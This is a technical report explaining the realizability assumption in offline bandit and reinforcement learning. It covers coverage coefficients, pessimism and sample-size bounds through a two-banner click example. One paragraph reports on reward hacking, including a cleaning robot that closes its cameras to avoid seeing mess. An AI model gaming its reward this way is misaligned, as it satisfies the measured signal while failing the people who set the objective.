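# Assuming the true reward lies in the chosen function class when learning from logged data

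## Logged data, reward functions and what realizability says

Offline learning means choosing a decision rule from records of past decisions, without trying anything new. Hospitals, shops and online courses routinely accumulate such records and often have little else to learn from. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, say the need for the method arises in settings where patients, users or students are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to get, and an algorithm that experiments on real people can do serious harm before it has learned much.

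Each record contains the outcome of the action someone took, but not the outcomes of the actions they passed over. To compare a new rule with the old one, a learner has to predict those missing rewards. It usually searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one that best fits the records, and many guarantees for this procedure assume that the set contains the function that generated the rewards. This assumption is called realizability, or, in statistics, a well-specified model. In *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012) stated it for an arbitrary finite set of functions, whereas earlier work had mostly required rewards to be linear, or nearly so, in known features. It remains a standard assumption in theory, for instance in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) and *Taming the Monster Every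 Context* (2026), both of which concern learners that can still gather new data.

### A log with two actions

Suppose a shop's website shows each visitor one of two banners, A or B, and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The site shows A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. Visitors click A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. A log of 10,000 visits will then contain about 9,900 showings of A, with about 4,950 clicks, and about 100 showings of B, with about 20 clicks. Later sections reuse this log.

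Each record has three parts: the situation x, the action a and the reward r. The situation, called the "context" in much of the literature, is whatever the decision maker sees before acting. The two-banner site has no information about its visitors, so it has only one situation. The action is the banner it shows. A policy π is any rule that gives each action a probability π(a | x) in each situation. The policy that chose the actions in the log is called the logging policy, written μ. Here, μ(A) = 0.99 and μ(B) = 0.01.

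The true reward r*(x, a) is the expected reward of action a in situation x. For the two banners, r*(A) = 0.5 and r*(B) = 0.2. "True" means only that r* gives the mean of the distribution that generated the recorded clicks. It does not imply that the shop should care about clicks.

The value of a policy is the reward it would earn on average:

V(π) = average over situations x of Σ_a π(a | x) · r*(x, a)

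Always showing A has value 0.5 and always showing B has value 0.2. The logging policy has value 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.497. A learner can gain at most 0.003 over the logging policy, and can lose 0.297 if it wrongly switches to B.

Real logs have the same columns. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released one from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion site, covering seven days in November 2019. In the campaign that drew on all 80 items, a uniformly random policy produced 1,374,327 records with a click rate of 0.35%. An adaptive policy, which came to favour some items, produced 12,168,084 with a click rate of 0.50%. Each row records the user's features, the item shown, its position on the page, whether the user clicked, and the policy's probability of showing that item in that position.

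The formula for V(π) uses the same r* for every policy, which is a separate assumption from realizability. The ZOZOTOWN page displays three items at once, and Saito and colleagues assume that a click depends only on the item and its position. If the neighbouring items also matter, an item's average click rate in the log partly reflects which items the logging policy placed beside it, and a new policy that changes the neighbours changes the average. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, reports that the relative appeal of the items changed within the week. The log cannot show whether the cause was a change in the items, the audience or the rest of the display.

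How much the log can tell about a policy depends on how often the log contains the actions that the policy would take. The coverage coefficient expresses this as a worst case:

C(π) = largest value, over situations and actions, of π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

C is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, for the policy that always shows A. It is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for an even split between the banners and 1/0.01 = 100 for the policy that always shows B. If μ never takes some action that π takes, C is infinite. Deliberately randomizing the logged actions limits C. In the random part of the ZOZOTOWN data, each of 80 items has the same chance of appearing at a given position, so C is at most 80 for any rule for filling that position.

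*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using the ratio. All-policy coverage takes the largest C over every policy under consideration, which is 100 in the two-banner log. Single-policy coverage uses C for the best policy only, which is 1.01 here because that policy always shows A. Because the gap can be this large, theorists often try to rely only on the weaker single-policy requirement, usually through pessimism, which ranks policies by the lowest value they could have under reward functions still consistent with the data.

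### Reward classes and reward regression

A reward class R is the set of candidate reward functions the learner searches. The simplest class consists of all tables with one entry for each pair of situation and action, where each entry can take any value. For the two banners, each table has two entries, and the class certainly contains r*, so no assumption is needed.

Tables stop working when situations vary too much to repeat. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who may never see exactly the same medical history and symptoms twice. If every patient had a separate row, each row would hold at most one observation, so most treatments would have no entry for most patients. Their bound for a learner that treats each situation separately grows with the number of situations. A function class that links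 situations can replace that number in the bound with the logarithm of the class's size.

Linear functions are the most studied way to make the link. The analyst chooses a feature map φ(x, a), which turns a situation and an action into a list of d numbers, and R consists of all weighted sums of those numbers. The features may come from domain knowledge or, as Foster and Rakhlin note, from the last hidden layer of a neural network trained beforehand. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, distinguishes two designs. A joint model has one set of weights for all actions, so every record informs every prediction, but it needs features that capture how situations and actions interact, which Aouali calls very hard to design. A disjoint model has separate weights for each action. It is the preferred design in recommender systems because it doesn't need such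 features, though it does need many records for every item. Beyond linear models, the analyst can make R a set of neural networks or decision forests, as in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025).

The banners show how a function class can link logged and unlogged actions. Suppose the analyst believes that B always earns exactly 0.3 less than A, and takes as R all functions with f(B) = f(A) − 0.3. This class contains r*. The 9,900 records of A now fix the prediction for B almost perfectly, and the learner could do without the records of B. Zhao and colleagues use a second measure of coverage that reflects this link. It is based on how far two functions in the class can differ on a given pair, relative to how far they differ on average over the log. With free tables the squared ratio for B is 100, the same as the coverage coefficient. With the linked class it is 1, because any two functions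 in the class differ by the same amount on both banners.

The linked class's entire advantage comes from assuming that the gap between A and B is 0.3, a figure that owes little to the log. If the true gap is different, the link will use data on A to push the estimate for B toward a wrong value just as efficiently.

Realizability also doesn't guarantee that data from one situation will help predict rewards in another. Agarwal and colleagues showed that, for learners that can experiment, realizability alone does not improve the worst-case rate. In their hard case, each function in the class assigns a favoured action to each situation independently of the others, so evidence from one situation doesn't help in the next. They also showed that any set of policies can arise from some reward class for which the total loss stays bounded however long learning runs. The learner does better when the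 logged data more sharply distinguishes r* from the other functions in R.

Given a class, the standard way to pick a function from it is reward regression, which chooses the member with the smallest average squared error on the logged rewards:

fitted function = the f in R that minimises (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i, a_i) − r_i)²

With a free table, this gives the average of the rewards recorded for each action. In each situation, the learner then typically takes the action with the highest fitted reward. Squared error suits this purpose because, for any f, the expected squared error on noisy rewards equals the average squared distance between f and r*, plus a noise term that does not depend on f. Agarwal and colleagues use this identity in their analysis. A click with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the noise term in the two-banner log is 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.2491. Even a function that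 matched r* perfectly would have an expected error of 0.2491. The learner does not know this minimum, so it cannot tell from an observed error of 0.254 whether the class is slightly wrong or the clicks are slightly noisier than expected. Saito and colleagues say of reward models in general that the extent of the misspecification is not easy to quantify from data.

### How close the class has to be

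Exact realizability means that r* is in R, so some function in the class equals the expected reward for every situation and every action. It puts no condition on the noise, and the learner does not have to know which function is the right one. The equality must hold even for situation-action pairs that never appear in the log, which are the pairs for which the learner needs the class.

When no function in R equals r*, the class is misspecified, and the theory needs a measure of how badly. The strictest measure in common use is the largest pointwise error of the best function in the class:

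ε_inf = smallest value, over f in R, of the largest |f(x, a) − r*(x, a)|

If the analyst in the linked class example assumes a gap of 0.1 when the true gap is 0.3, the best compromise predicts 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. Each prediction is off by 0.1, so ε_inf = 0.1. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prefer this measure for learning under one distribution and acting under another, because it ensures that at least one function in the class is accurate wherever the new policy leads. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) also measures error pointwise, and its benchmark is the best policy under the true reward, whether or not the class can represent that reward.

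A looser measure averages the squared error over the log. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, define the misspecification error as the smallest average of (f(x, a) − r*(x, a))² that any f in R attains, with situations and actions distributed as in the data. Reward regression tries to reach this minimum, which is never larger than the square of ε_inf. Unlike ε_inf, it depends on the logging policy, so the same class can have a small error under one log and a large error under another. An action with probability 0.01 in the log contributes only a hundredth of its squared error to the average.

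A few candidate functions for the two banners make the difference concrete.

| Candidate | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Largest error | Average squared error under the log | Banner with the higher prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Wrong on B only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.0049 | B |
| Slightly wrong on both | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.0049 | A |
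| Too low by 0.2 on both | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | A |

The function that is wrong only on B is off by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it would lead the shop to switch to the worse banner. Yet its average squared error under the log is 0.01 × 0.7² = 0.0049, the same as that of the function that is off by a harmless 0.07 on each banner. Under the policy that always shows B, the first function's average squared error is 0.49, a hundred times larger, while the second's is still 0.0049. Amortila and colleagues build their central counterexample on this pattern, with a bad function that concentrates its errors on a region rare in the data. A later section works out when reward regression picks such a function.

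The function in the last row of the table has about eight times the average squared error of the function that ruins the shop, yet it leads to no mistakes, because choosing an action depends only on differences between actions in the same situation. Lee and colleagues use this to weaken the realizability assumption. They let r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x), where f* must belong to the class but b* can be any function of the situation alone. For example, b* could represent a holiday that raises clicks on every banner by the same amount. Ordinary reward regression has to fit b* as well as f*, and can go wrong as a result. Regression on the difference between two rewards logged in the same situation cancels b*, but it requires logs with at least two actions per situation.

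The agnostic setting assumes nothing about how close R comes to r*. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) compares it with the realizable setting. Under realizability, the learner competes with the best possible policy, because the function that produces it is in the class. In the agnostic setting, the learner competes with the best policy in some chosen set, and that policy may be poor. If the set of policies for the shop contained only "always B" and "B nine times in ten", the learner could meet an agnostic guarantee with a value near 0.23, less than half of what A earns. Simchi-Levi and Xu also point out that any realizable problem can be recast as an agnostic one by taking the policies that the functions in R induce. The agnostic setting is therefore more general. Its benchmark is a good one when realizability holds, because the induced policies then include the best possible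 policy.

All of this applies to problems with one decision at a time. When actions also change later situations, the function to learn is a value function, which gives the expected total of future rewards. Jiang and Xie stress that having this function in the class is often not enough to learn it, which would surprise someone used to ordinary regression.

### A wrong class, a short log and a wrong reward

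A policy learned from logged data may perform poorly because the function class doesn't contain the true reward function r*, because there is too little data, or because the recorded reward isn't what the designer wanted. Realizability rules out only the first cause, but the terminology makes the three easy to confuse.

Even when the class contains the true reward function, a learner with too little data can prefer the wrong banner. Suppose the learner uses free tables, so that realizability holds, but has only 1,000 records. About ten of them will show B. If exactly ten do, there is about a 3% chance that five or more end in a click, and B will then look at least as good as A, whose average will be close to 0.5. More records reduce this error. For a finite class that contains r*, the average squared error of the fitted function falls in proportion to log(|R|/δ)/n, where |R| is the number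 of functions, n is the number of records and δ is the accepted probability of failure. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* uses this standard rate. More records do not remove the error from a misspecified class. An analyst who fixes the gap between the banners at 0.1 will still be wrong about at least one of them after a billion records.

If the site had never shown B, a longer log collected the same way would add no information about it. Zhao and colleagues note that the reward of an action outside the log is unidentifiable without structural assumptions that tie actions together. The linked class is such an assumption, and the prediction for B would depend entirely on it. Aouali describes how this problem arises in catalogues with thousands or millions of items. The logging policy rarely or never selects many of them in some situations, so the reward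 model extrapolates there, which adds error if the model is misspecified.

A richer function class or a longer log cannot fix a wrongly designed reward, which is a different failure from r* lying outside R. In the ZOZOTOWN data, as *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* points out, the recorded event is a click, not a purchase. Suppose visitors click banner A 50% of the time and banner B 20% of the time, but one click in 50 on A leads to a sale, compared with one in four on B. Then A sells to 1% of visitors and B to 5%. If R contains every possible table of rewards, it contains r*, and with unlimited data the learner will estimate r*(A) = 0.5 and r*(B) = 0.2 without error. It will then choose A, and the shop will lose four fifths of the sales that B would have brought.

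Research on reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by effective but unintended means, uses similar terms for a different problem. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), r* is the unobserved objective that developers actually want, and "reward misspecification" means that the proxy used in training fails to order outputs as that objective would. In this report, r* is the average of whatever the log recorded, and misspecification means that the function class does not contain r*. Either problem can occur without the other. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and closes its cameras. A very simple class could represent that reward exactly. Conversely, a hospital might record precisely the outcome it cares about and still fit it with a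 linear model that is badly wrong for rare treatments. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that reward hacking often reflects an agent optimising its objective exactly as specified. Estimating such an objective more accurately gives no protection and may make the exploitation more thorough.

Because numerical rewards are hard to design, some researchers ask people to compare outcomes instead. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) give this reason for learning from preferences in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and they too assume that the true reward belongs to the reward class. With comparisons, "true reward" means the latent function that is supposed to generate people's choices. If a clinician prefers whichever treatment course looks tidier on the chart, the latent reward measures tidiness rather than patient health, and the assumption still holds if the class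 contains that reward.

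## Deriving a guarantee when the class contains the true reward

If the reward class R contains the true reward r*, an analyst can bound how much a learned policy loses through having too little data. Suppose that R is finite, that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the n records are independent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a suitable learner returns a policy whose value falls short of the value of any other policy π by at most about

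√( C(π) · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here C(π) is the coverage coefficient of π, and log is the natural logarithm. The bound holds for every π at once, including the best one. The proof first shows that regression finds a function close to r* on the logged data, then uses the coverage coefficient to show that this function is also close to r* under π, and finally uses pessimism to choose a policy. Both the regression and pessimism steps require realizability.

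### Regression finds a function close to the true reward

Let f̂ be the function that reward regression picks from R. To see how far f̂ can be from r*, compare the squared error of any candidate f with that of r* on record i:

Z_i(f) = (f(x_i, a_i) − r_i)² − (r*(x_i, a_i) − r_i)²

The noise term is the same for both functions, so the expected value of Z_i(f) is d(f), the average squared distance between f and r* under the log. In a finite log, a function far from r* may still have a lower loss than r* by chance, and the more candidates R contains, the more likely it is that at least one of them does.

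Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent quantities can stray from its expectation, limits this luck. It is tighter for quantities with a small variance, and Z_i(f) has a small variance when f is near r*. The difference of squares factors into f − r* times f + r* − 2r, and the second factor is never larger than 2 in size, so the variance is at most 4d(f). Write L for log(|R|/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in R satisfies

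d(f) ≤ (average of Z_i(f) over the log) + √(8 · d(f) · L/n) + 2L/(3n)

The chance of a misleading average falls exponentially with n. The analyst can therefore allow each of the |R| functions a failure probability of δ/|R|, and the class size enters the bound only through log(|R|/δ).

The proof now needs realizability for the first time. Since r* is in R and f̂ has the lowest loss in R, f̂ fits the log at least as well as r* does, so the average of Z_i(f̂) is zero or negative. Dropping that term and solving for d(f̂) gives

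d(f̂) ≤ 10 · L/n

If r* were outside R, the average of Z_i(f̂) could be positive and stay positive no matter how long the log became. A low loss would then mean only that f̂ fits better than the other candidates, not that it is close to r*.

### The coverage coefficient carries the error to another policy

The bound on d(f̂) applies to the actions in the log, but the analyst wants to know about a policy π that takes actions in different proportions. Jiang and Xie state as a lemma that the average of a non-negative quantity under a new distribution is at most its average under the old one, times the largest ratio of the new distribution to the old. Here the quantity is the squared error of f̂, and the largest ratio is C(π).

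Let V_f(π) be the value that π would have if f were the true reward. An average absolute error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error, so

|V_f̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √( C(π) · d(f̂) )

This step assumes nothing about R and would hold for any function. It also gives a worst-case bound, which f̂ reaches only if all its errors are on the actions that π takes most often relative to the log.

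Amortila and colleagues interpret the factor C as a reduction in the effective sample size, and cite results showing that no method can avoid this reduction in general. In the two-banner log, the policy that always shows B has C = 100, so the effective sample size for evaluating it is 100 rather than 10,000, which is about the number of times the site showed B.

### Pessimism removes the need to cover every policy

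A greedy learner takes the action with the highest fitted reward in each situation. The resulting policy π̂ maximises V_f̂, and its shortfall against a policy π splits into three brackets:

V(π) − V(π̂) = [V(π) − V_f̂(π)] + [V_f̂(π) − V_f̂(π̂)] + [V_f̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises V_f̂. The first bracket is small if the log covers π. The last bracket is small if the log covers π̂, but we can't check this in advance because π̂ depends on the data. Maximising V_f̂ also favours policies whose values noise has inflated, and the noise is greatest for actions that are rare in the log. A guarantee for the greedy learner therefore has to assume all-policy coverage, meaning that C is bounded for every policy the learner might return.

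A pessimistic learner avoids this requirement. It keeps every function that fits the log nearly as well as f̂ does:

confidence set = { f in R : loss(f) ≤ loss(f̂) + 8L/(3n) }

It then gives each policy the lowest value that any function in this set assigns to it,

V_low(π) = smallest V_f(π) over f in the confidence set

and returns the policy π̂ with the highest V_low.

This is where the proof needs realizability again. If r* is in R, Bernstein's inequality guarantees that its loss exceeds that of f̂ by at most 8L/(3n), so r* stays in the confidence set. The minimum over the set then can't exceed the value under r*, and V_low(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy. For any π, it follows that

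V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − V_low(π̂) ≤ V(π) − V_low(π) ≤ √( 14 · C(π) · L/n )

The first inequality holds because V_low(π̂) is a lower bound on V(π̂), and the second because π̂ maximises V_low. The last follows from the regression and coverage arguments, since every function in the confidence set has an average squared distance of at most 14L/n from r*. The resulting bound depends on C(π) but not on the coverage of π̂.

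In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) give this argument for linear rewards. They assume the distribution of situations is known, so that the learner can calculate V_f(π). They call a confidence set "pessimism-valid" if, with high probability, it contains the true parameter and all its members lie close to that parameter. A set containing only the true parameter would give a shortfall of zero, but because rewards are noisy, the learner needs a larger set to be reasonably sure of including it.

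If r* is missing from the set, V_low may be higher than the true value, and the learner may choose a policy because its value is overestimated. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets the threshold high enough to keep the true function, or its best approximation in the class, inside the set. Setting this threshold requires knowing the misspecification level. Under exact realizability that level is zero, so the threshold depends only on |R|, n and δ.

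Pessimism can change which banner a learner picks from the 1,000-record log of the two-banner site. Suppose that 495 of the 990 visitors who saw banner A clicked, as did six of the ten who saw banner B. Regression with free tables estimates 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so a greedy learner switches to B and loses 0.3 clicks per visitor. For tables, Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from each estimate and replace negative results with zero. The penalty is √(4 · log(2SA/δ)/N), where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and N the number of records of that situation-action pair. With δ = 0.05, it is 0.13 for banner A and 1.32 for banner B. The lower bounds are then 0.37 and 0, so a learner that picks the higher bound stays with banner A.

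The same caution would make the shop keep showing A even if B were the better banner, because B's lower bound would still be zero after nine clicks in ten showings. The theorem allows for this, since its bound on the shortfall against "always show B" includes the factor C = 100 and is too large to rule out such a loss. It guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well. Jiang and Xie see an advantage in this form of guarantee because it remains useful when the log covers the best policy poorly. The analyst can still compare the learner with a good policy that the log does cover. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, similarly note that pessimistic estimates in general need to be sharp for only one good policy.

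### How many records the guarantee requires

Setting all constants to one, and asking for a shortfall of at most 0.1, gives

n = C(π) · log(|R|/δ) / 0.1²

Suppose C = 10 and δ = 0.05. A class of a million functions has log(20,000,000) ≈ 16.8, so the learner needs about 17,000 records. Answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about how rewards depend on the situation and action would define a class of about this size. Doubling the questions to 40 gives about 10¹² functions and raises the requirement to about 31,000 records.

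| Functions in R | C | Largest shortfall | Records needed, with constants set to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10 | 0.1 | 17,000 |
| 10¹² | 10 | 0.1 | 31,000 |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 0.1 | 168,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 0.01 | 1,700,000 |

Making the class a million times larger less than doubles the number of records required. That number grows tenfold when the coverage coefficient is ten times larger, and a hundredfold when the accuracy must be ten times finer. The choice between single-policy and all-policy coverage can therefore matter more than the size of the class. In the two-banner log, C is 1.01 for the best policy and 100 for the worst-covered one. With a million functions and the same accuracy, a pessimistic learner needs about 1,700 records to compete with the best policy, while the guarantee for a greedy learner requires about 168,000.

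The true constants are larger than one. With the constant of 14 from the derivation above, the 17,000 records become about 235,000. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025), allows noisier rewards and has a factor of 128/3, about 43, in front of the logarithm. Such formulas are better for comparing designs than for deciding when a log is long enough. They are also worst-case bounds, so a particular problem may need far fewer records.

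### Infinite classes and the price of a larger class

Most classes used in practice, including all linear ones, are infinite, so a bound that depends on log|R| is useless for them. The usual remedy is to approximate R with an ε-net, a finite subset of R such that every function in R is within ε of some member at every situation and action. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-net. The proof then uses the net in place of R, which replaces log|R| with log N(ε) and adds a small error because r* may not be in the net.

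For linear functions with d features and weights of size at most B, the covering number is of order (1 + B/ε)^d, so its logarithm is roughly d · log(1 + B/ε). With ten features, B = 1 and a spacing ε of 1/100,000, the logarithm is about 115, and the previous formula with C = 10 gives a requirement of about 118,000 records. With 100 features and a spacing of 1/1,000,000, the requirement is about 1.4 million. The number of features replaces the class size in the formula, and the requirement grows in proportion to it. Pace and colleagues instead count brackets, which are pairs of functions that enclose members of the class from below and above, and their bound for linear rewards also grows as d times a logarithm.

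Richer classes can require far more data. If the analyst assumes only that the reward is a function of ten numerical features and never changes faster than some fixed rate, the best achievable squared error falls as n^(−1/6). With C = 10, a shortfall of 0.1 requires a squared error of 0.001 under the log, and therefore about 10¹⁸ records. Both papers by Zhao and colleagues exclude classes like this one by assuming that N(ε) grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, a condition they call mild.

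Adding functions to R can only make it more likely that R contains r*, but it also raises the covering number, so more records are needed. The functions in the confidence set can also differ more on rarely logged actions, which lowers V_low for policies that use those actions. The theorem gives the number of records each class needs but not whether the class contains r*, and a choice based on the bound alone would always favour the smallest class.

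### What linear and general theorems assume

Theorems about linear rewards often include realizability in the problem description. For instance, Li and colleagues set the expected reward equal to φ(x, a) · θ* for some unknown weights θ*. Theorems about general classes usually state realizability as a separate, named assumption. Linearity is a much stronger assumption than membership in some class because it specifies how rewards for different situations and actions relate to each other. In return, it provides explicit measures of coverage and confidence sets that a computer can search.

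Consider a log in which half the patients received one pill and half received two. A new policy would give everyone three. No record contains three pills, so C is infinite and the finite-class bound is useless. Now suppose that the expected reward is a straight line in the dose, with features φ = (1, dose). For linear classes, the number that replaces C for a given dose is

φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log

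This number is 2 for either of the logged doses, 10 for three pills and 26 for four, so the unlogged dose of three requires as much data as an action with C = 10 in the earlier calculation. In Jiang and Xie's geometric description, the log has to cover the directions in feature space that the new policy uses, but it doesn't have to cover the actions themselves.

Replacing C in this way uses realizability a third time. The density ratio C bounds the growth of any error, but the class-based measure bounds only the growth of differences between two functions in the class. It therefore applies to f̂ − r* only if r* is in the class too. If three pills are toxic and the true curve bends down after two, the number 10 does not limit how wrong the prediction can be.

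Li and colleagues show that, with linear rewards, the log needs to cover only the average features under the target policy. Suppose a policy gives one pill to half the patients and three to the rest. Its average features are the same as if everyone got two pills, and because the reward is linear, so is its value. Their bound for this policy contains √2 ≈ 1.41. An earlier bound for the same learning rule instead contains the average of √2 and √10, which is about 2.29.

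| Result | Assumption about the true reward | How the size of the class enters | How coverage enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-class proof above | It belongs to R | Logarithm of the number of functions | Largest density ratio, C(π) |
| Li and colleagues | It is a weighted sum of known features | Number of features | Average features under the best policy, relative to the features in the log |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | It belongs to a known class of functions with values from 0 to 1 | Logarithm of the covering number | How far functions that agree on the log can differ on the best policy's actions |
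| Wang and colleagues | Bounded losses only | Logarithm of the number of policies | Ratios of action probabilities |

The general theorems also assume that the learner can carry out the necessary calculations. Zhao and colleagues assume one routine that finds the best-fitting function and another that calculates the penalty for each situation and action. Both have formulas when rewards are linear or tabular. For neural networks, practitioners often treat the last hidden layer as a fixed feature map and apply the linear penalty, but Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the theoretical guarantee. A network may therefore be large enough to contain r*, as the theorem requires, and still leave the analyst without a valid confidence set.

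### Why theorists keep the assumption

As the dose example shows, realizability allows a log to provide information about actions it doesn't contain. It also allows records from one situation to inform estimates for another. For example, an analyst might want to estimate the click rates of two banners for each of a million kinds of visitor, in steps of 0.1. A class containing every possible table has 11^2,000,000 members and, by the earlier formula with C = 10, requires about 4.8 billion records. If the analyst can instead describe the click rates with 20 yes-or-no questions, 17,000 records are enough, however many kinds of visitor there are. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) assumes realizability to obtain bounds that do not depend on the number of contexts, and describes the assumption as standard in its field.

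Realizability also explains why the squared error falls as 1/n. The variance of Z_i(f) shrinks as f approaches r*, so comparisons between r* and functions close to it are less noisy. Suppose instead that the true reward is 0.5 everywhere and the class contains only the constants 0.4 and 0.6. The two fit equally well on average but are 0.2 apart, so the noise in comparing them does not shrink. If the true reward is slightly above or below 0.5, one constant is slightly better, and the learner may need very many records to find out which. For such classes, the excess loss over the best candidate falls only as 1/√n in the worst case.

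A squared error of order 1/n normally gives a shortfall in value of order 1/√n, because the proof takes a square root. The shortfall can be smaller when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as is common in fine-tuning language models. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, the shortfall in the penalised objective is proportional to the squared reward error. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues uses this to show that, when the logging policy is the reference policy, the number of records needs to grow only as 1/ε for a target shortfall ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes about ten times as many records instead of a hundred. In 2026 Zhao and colleagues proved the same rate for the KL divergence with its two arguments reversed. As the penalty becomes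 weaker, the required number of records returns to order 1/ε². For certain stronger penalties, the guarantee in the 2025 paper needs neither pessimism nor the coverage condition, but it still assumes that the true reward is in the class.

Assuming that r* is in the class also makes the computation easier. The learner can use regression instead of searching directly over policies, because a good enough estimate of the reward leads directly to a good policy. Simchi-Levi and Xu, writing about learners that collect new data, contrast the two methods. Common software does least-squares regression efficiently for many classes, while direct search over policies amounts to a classification problem that is intractable in general, even for simple sets of policies.

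Wang and colleagues prove a pessimistic guarantee for one-step problems without assuming that a class contains the true reward. They estimate each policy's value by reweighting the logged losses, which requires known logging probabilities, and their guarantee compares the learned policy only with the best policy in a chosen set. With many steps, learning without such assumptions can require prohibitively many samples. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, cites a worst-case lower bound for H successive decisions with A actions each. Without further structure, the number of samples is at least of order A^H/ε², provided that there are enough policies and situations. With two actions, A^H is 2 for one decision and about a million for 20, and setting ε = 0.1 multiplies these figures by a hundred. Li describes assuming a realizable class of models or value functions as a popular way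 around this bound.

Realizability is also useful because it isolates the error that comes from limited data. Every term in the finite-class bound shrinks as n grows, so theorists can compare algorithms by the number of records they need. Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that r* lies in the class for this reason, "to ensure that ε-optimality is achievable".

Whether the assumption is weak or strong depends on what it is compared with. Simchi-Levi and Xu call it standard and "minimal". Pace and colleagues list it among the standard assumptions in learning from preferences. Wang and colleagues, who work without it, describe methods that rely on it as "substantially restricted in scope". These descriptions are compatible. The assumption is weaker than linearity because it allows any function class, but it still requires the class the analyst chooses to contain the exact true reward function.

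The usual two-stage method of training language models on human comparisons fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) call realizability of the true reward the "key assumption" behind this method. They describe the fully realizable case, in which the policy class also contains the best policy, as "often unrealistic in practice", but defend it as "a clean baseline" on which most earlier theory has concentrated. They doubt it partly because the reward model and the policy can differ widely in size, and so in what they can represent. In a well-known system from 2022, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

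## Adding the dynamics in problems with many steps

The guarantee for a class that contains r* covers one decision at a time. When an action also affects which situations come next, even a learner with the exact r* can choose badly. Suppose a visitor who sees banner A never comes back, while a visitor who sees banner B returns the next day with probability 0.8 and then sees A. The expected clicks per showing are still 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. But opening with B now gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 expected clicks over the two days, compared with 0.5 for opening with A. To find the better opening, the learner also needs a function class that captures how visitors move from one situation to the next.

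### Rewards and value functions

When actions can change the situation, theorists call it a state, written s. Each record now contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state s′. Later rewards count for less, because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

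The value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted total after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r*(s, a) + γ · average of Q^π(s′, π) over the next states s′

Here Q^π(s′, π) is the average of Q^π over the actions that π takes in s′. The optimal value function Q* satisfies the same equation with π's actions in s′ replaced by the best one, and a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q* is optimal. With only one step, nothing follows the reward, so Q^π and Q* both equal r*, and the same function class can be used for both.

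With more steps, a simple reward can have a complicated value function. In an online shop with a million product pages and a reward of 1 for reaching the checkout page, one yes-or-no feature describes the reward. The value of a page is the discounted chance that a visitor there eventually reaches checkout, which could differ for every page. This can also happen when the dynamics are simple. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If the reward is 1 when the state after ten steps is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise, then the reward has a single jump as a function of that state, but the value has 2,047 jumps as a function of the starting state.

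The value function can also be simpler than the reward function. Suppose product page s pays 1 − p(s) immediately and then leads, with probability p(s), to a final page that pays 1, and otherwise to a final page that pays nothing. Without discounting, every product page has value 1, however irregular the numbers p(s) are. A class with one value function can therefore contain the truth, while a reward class would need a separate entry for each page. In general, r* equals Q^π minus the discounted average of the next values, so complicated transitions can make r* complicated even when Q^π is simple.

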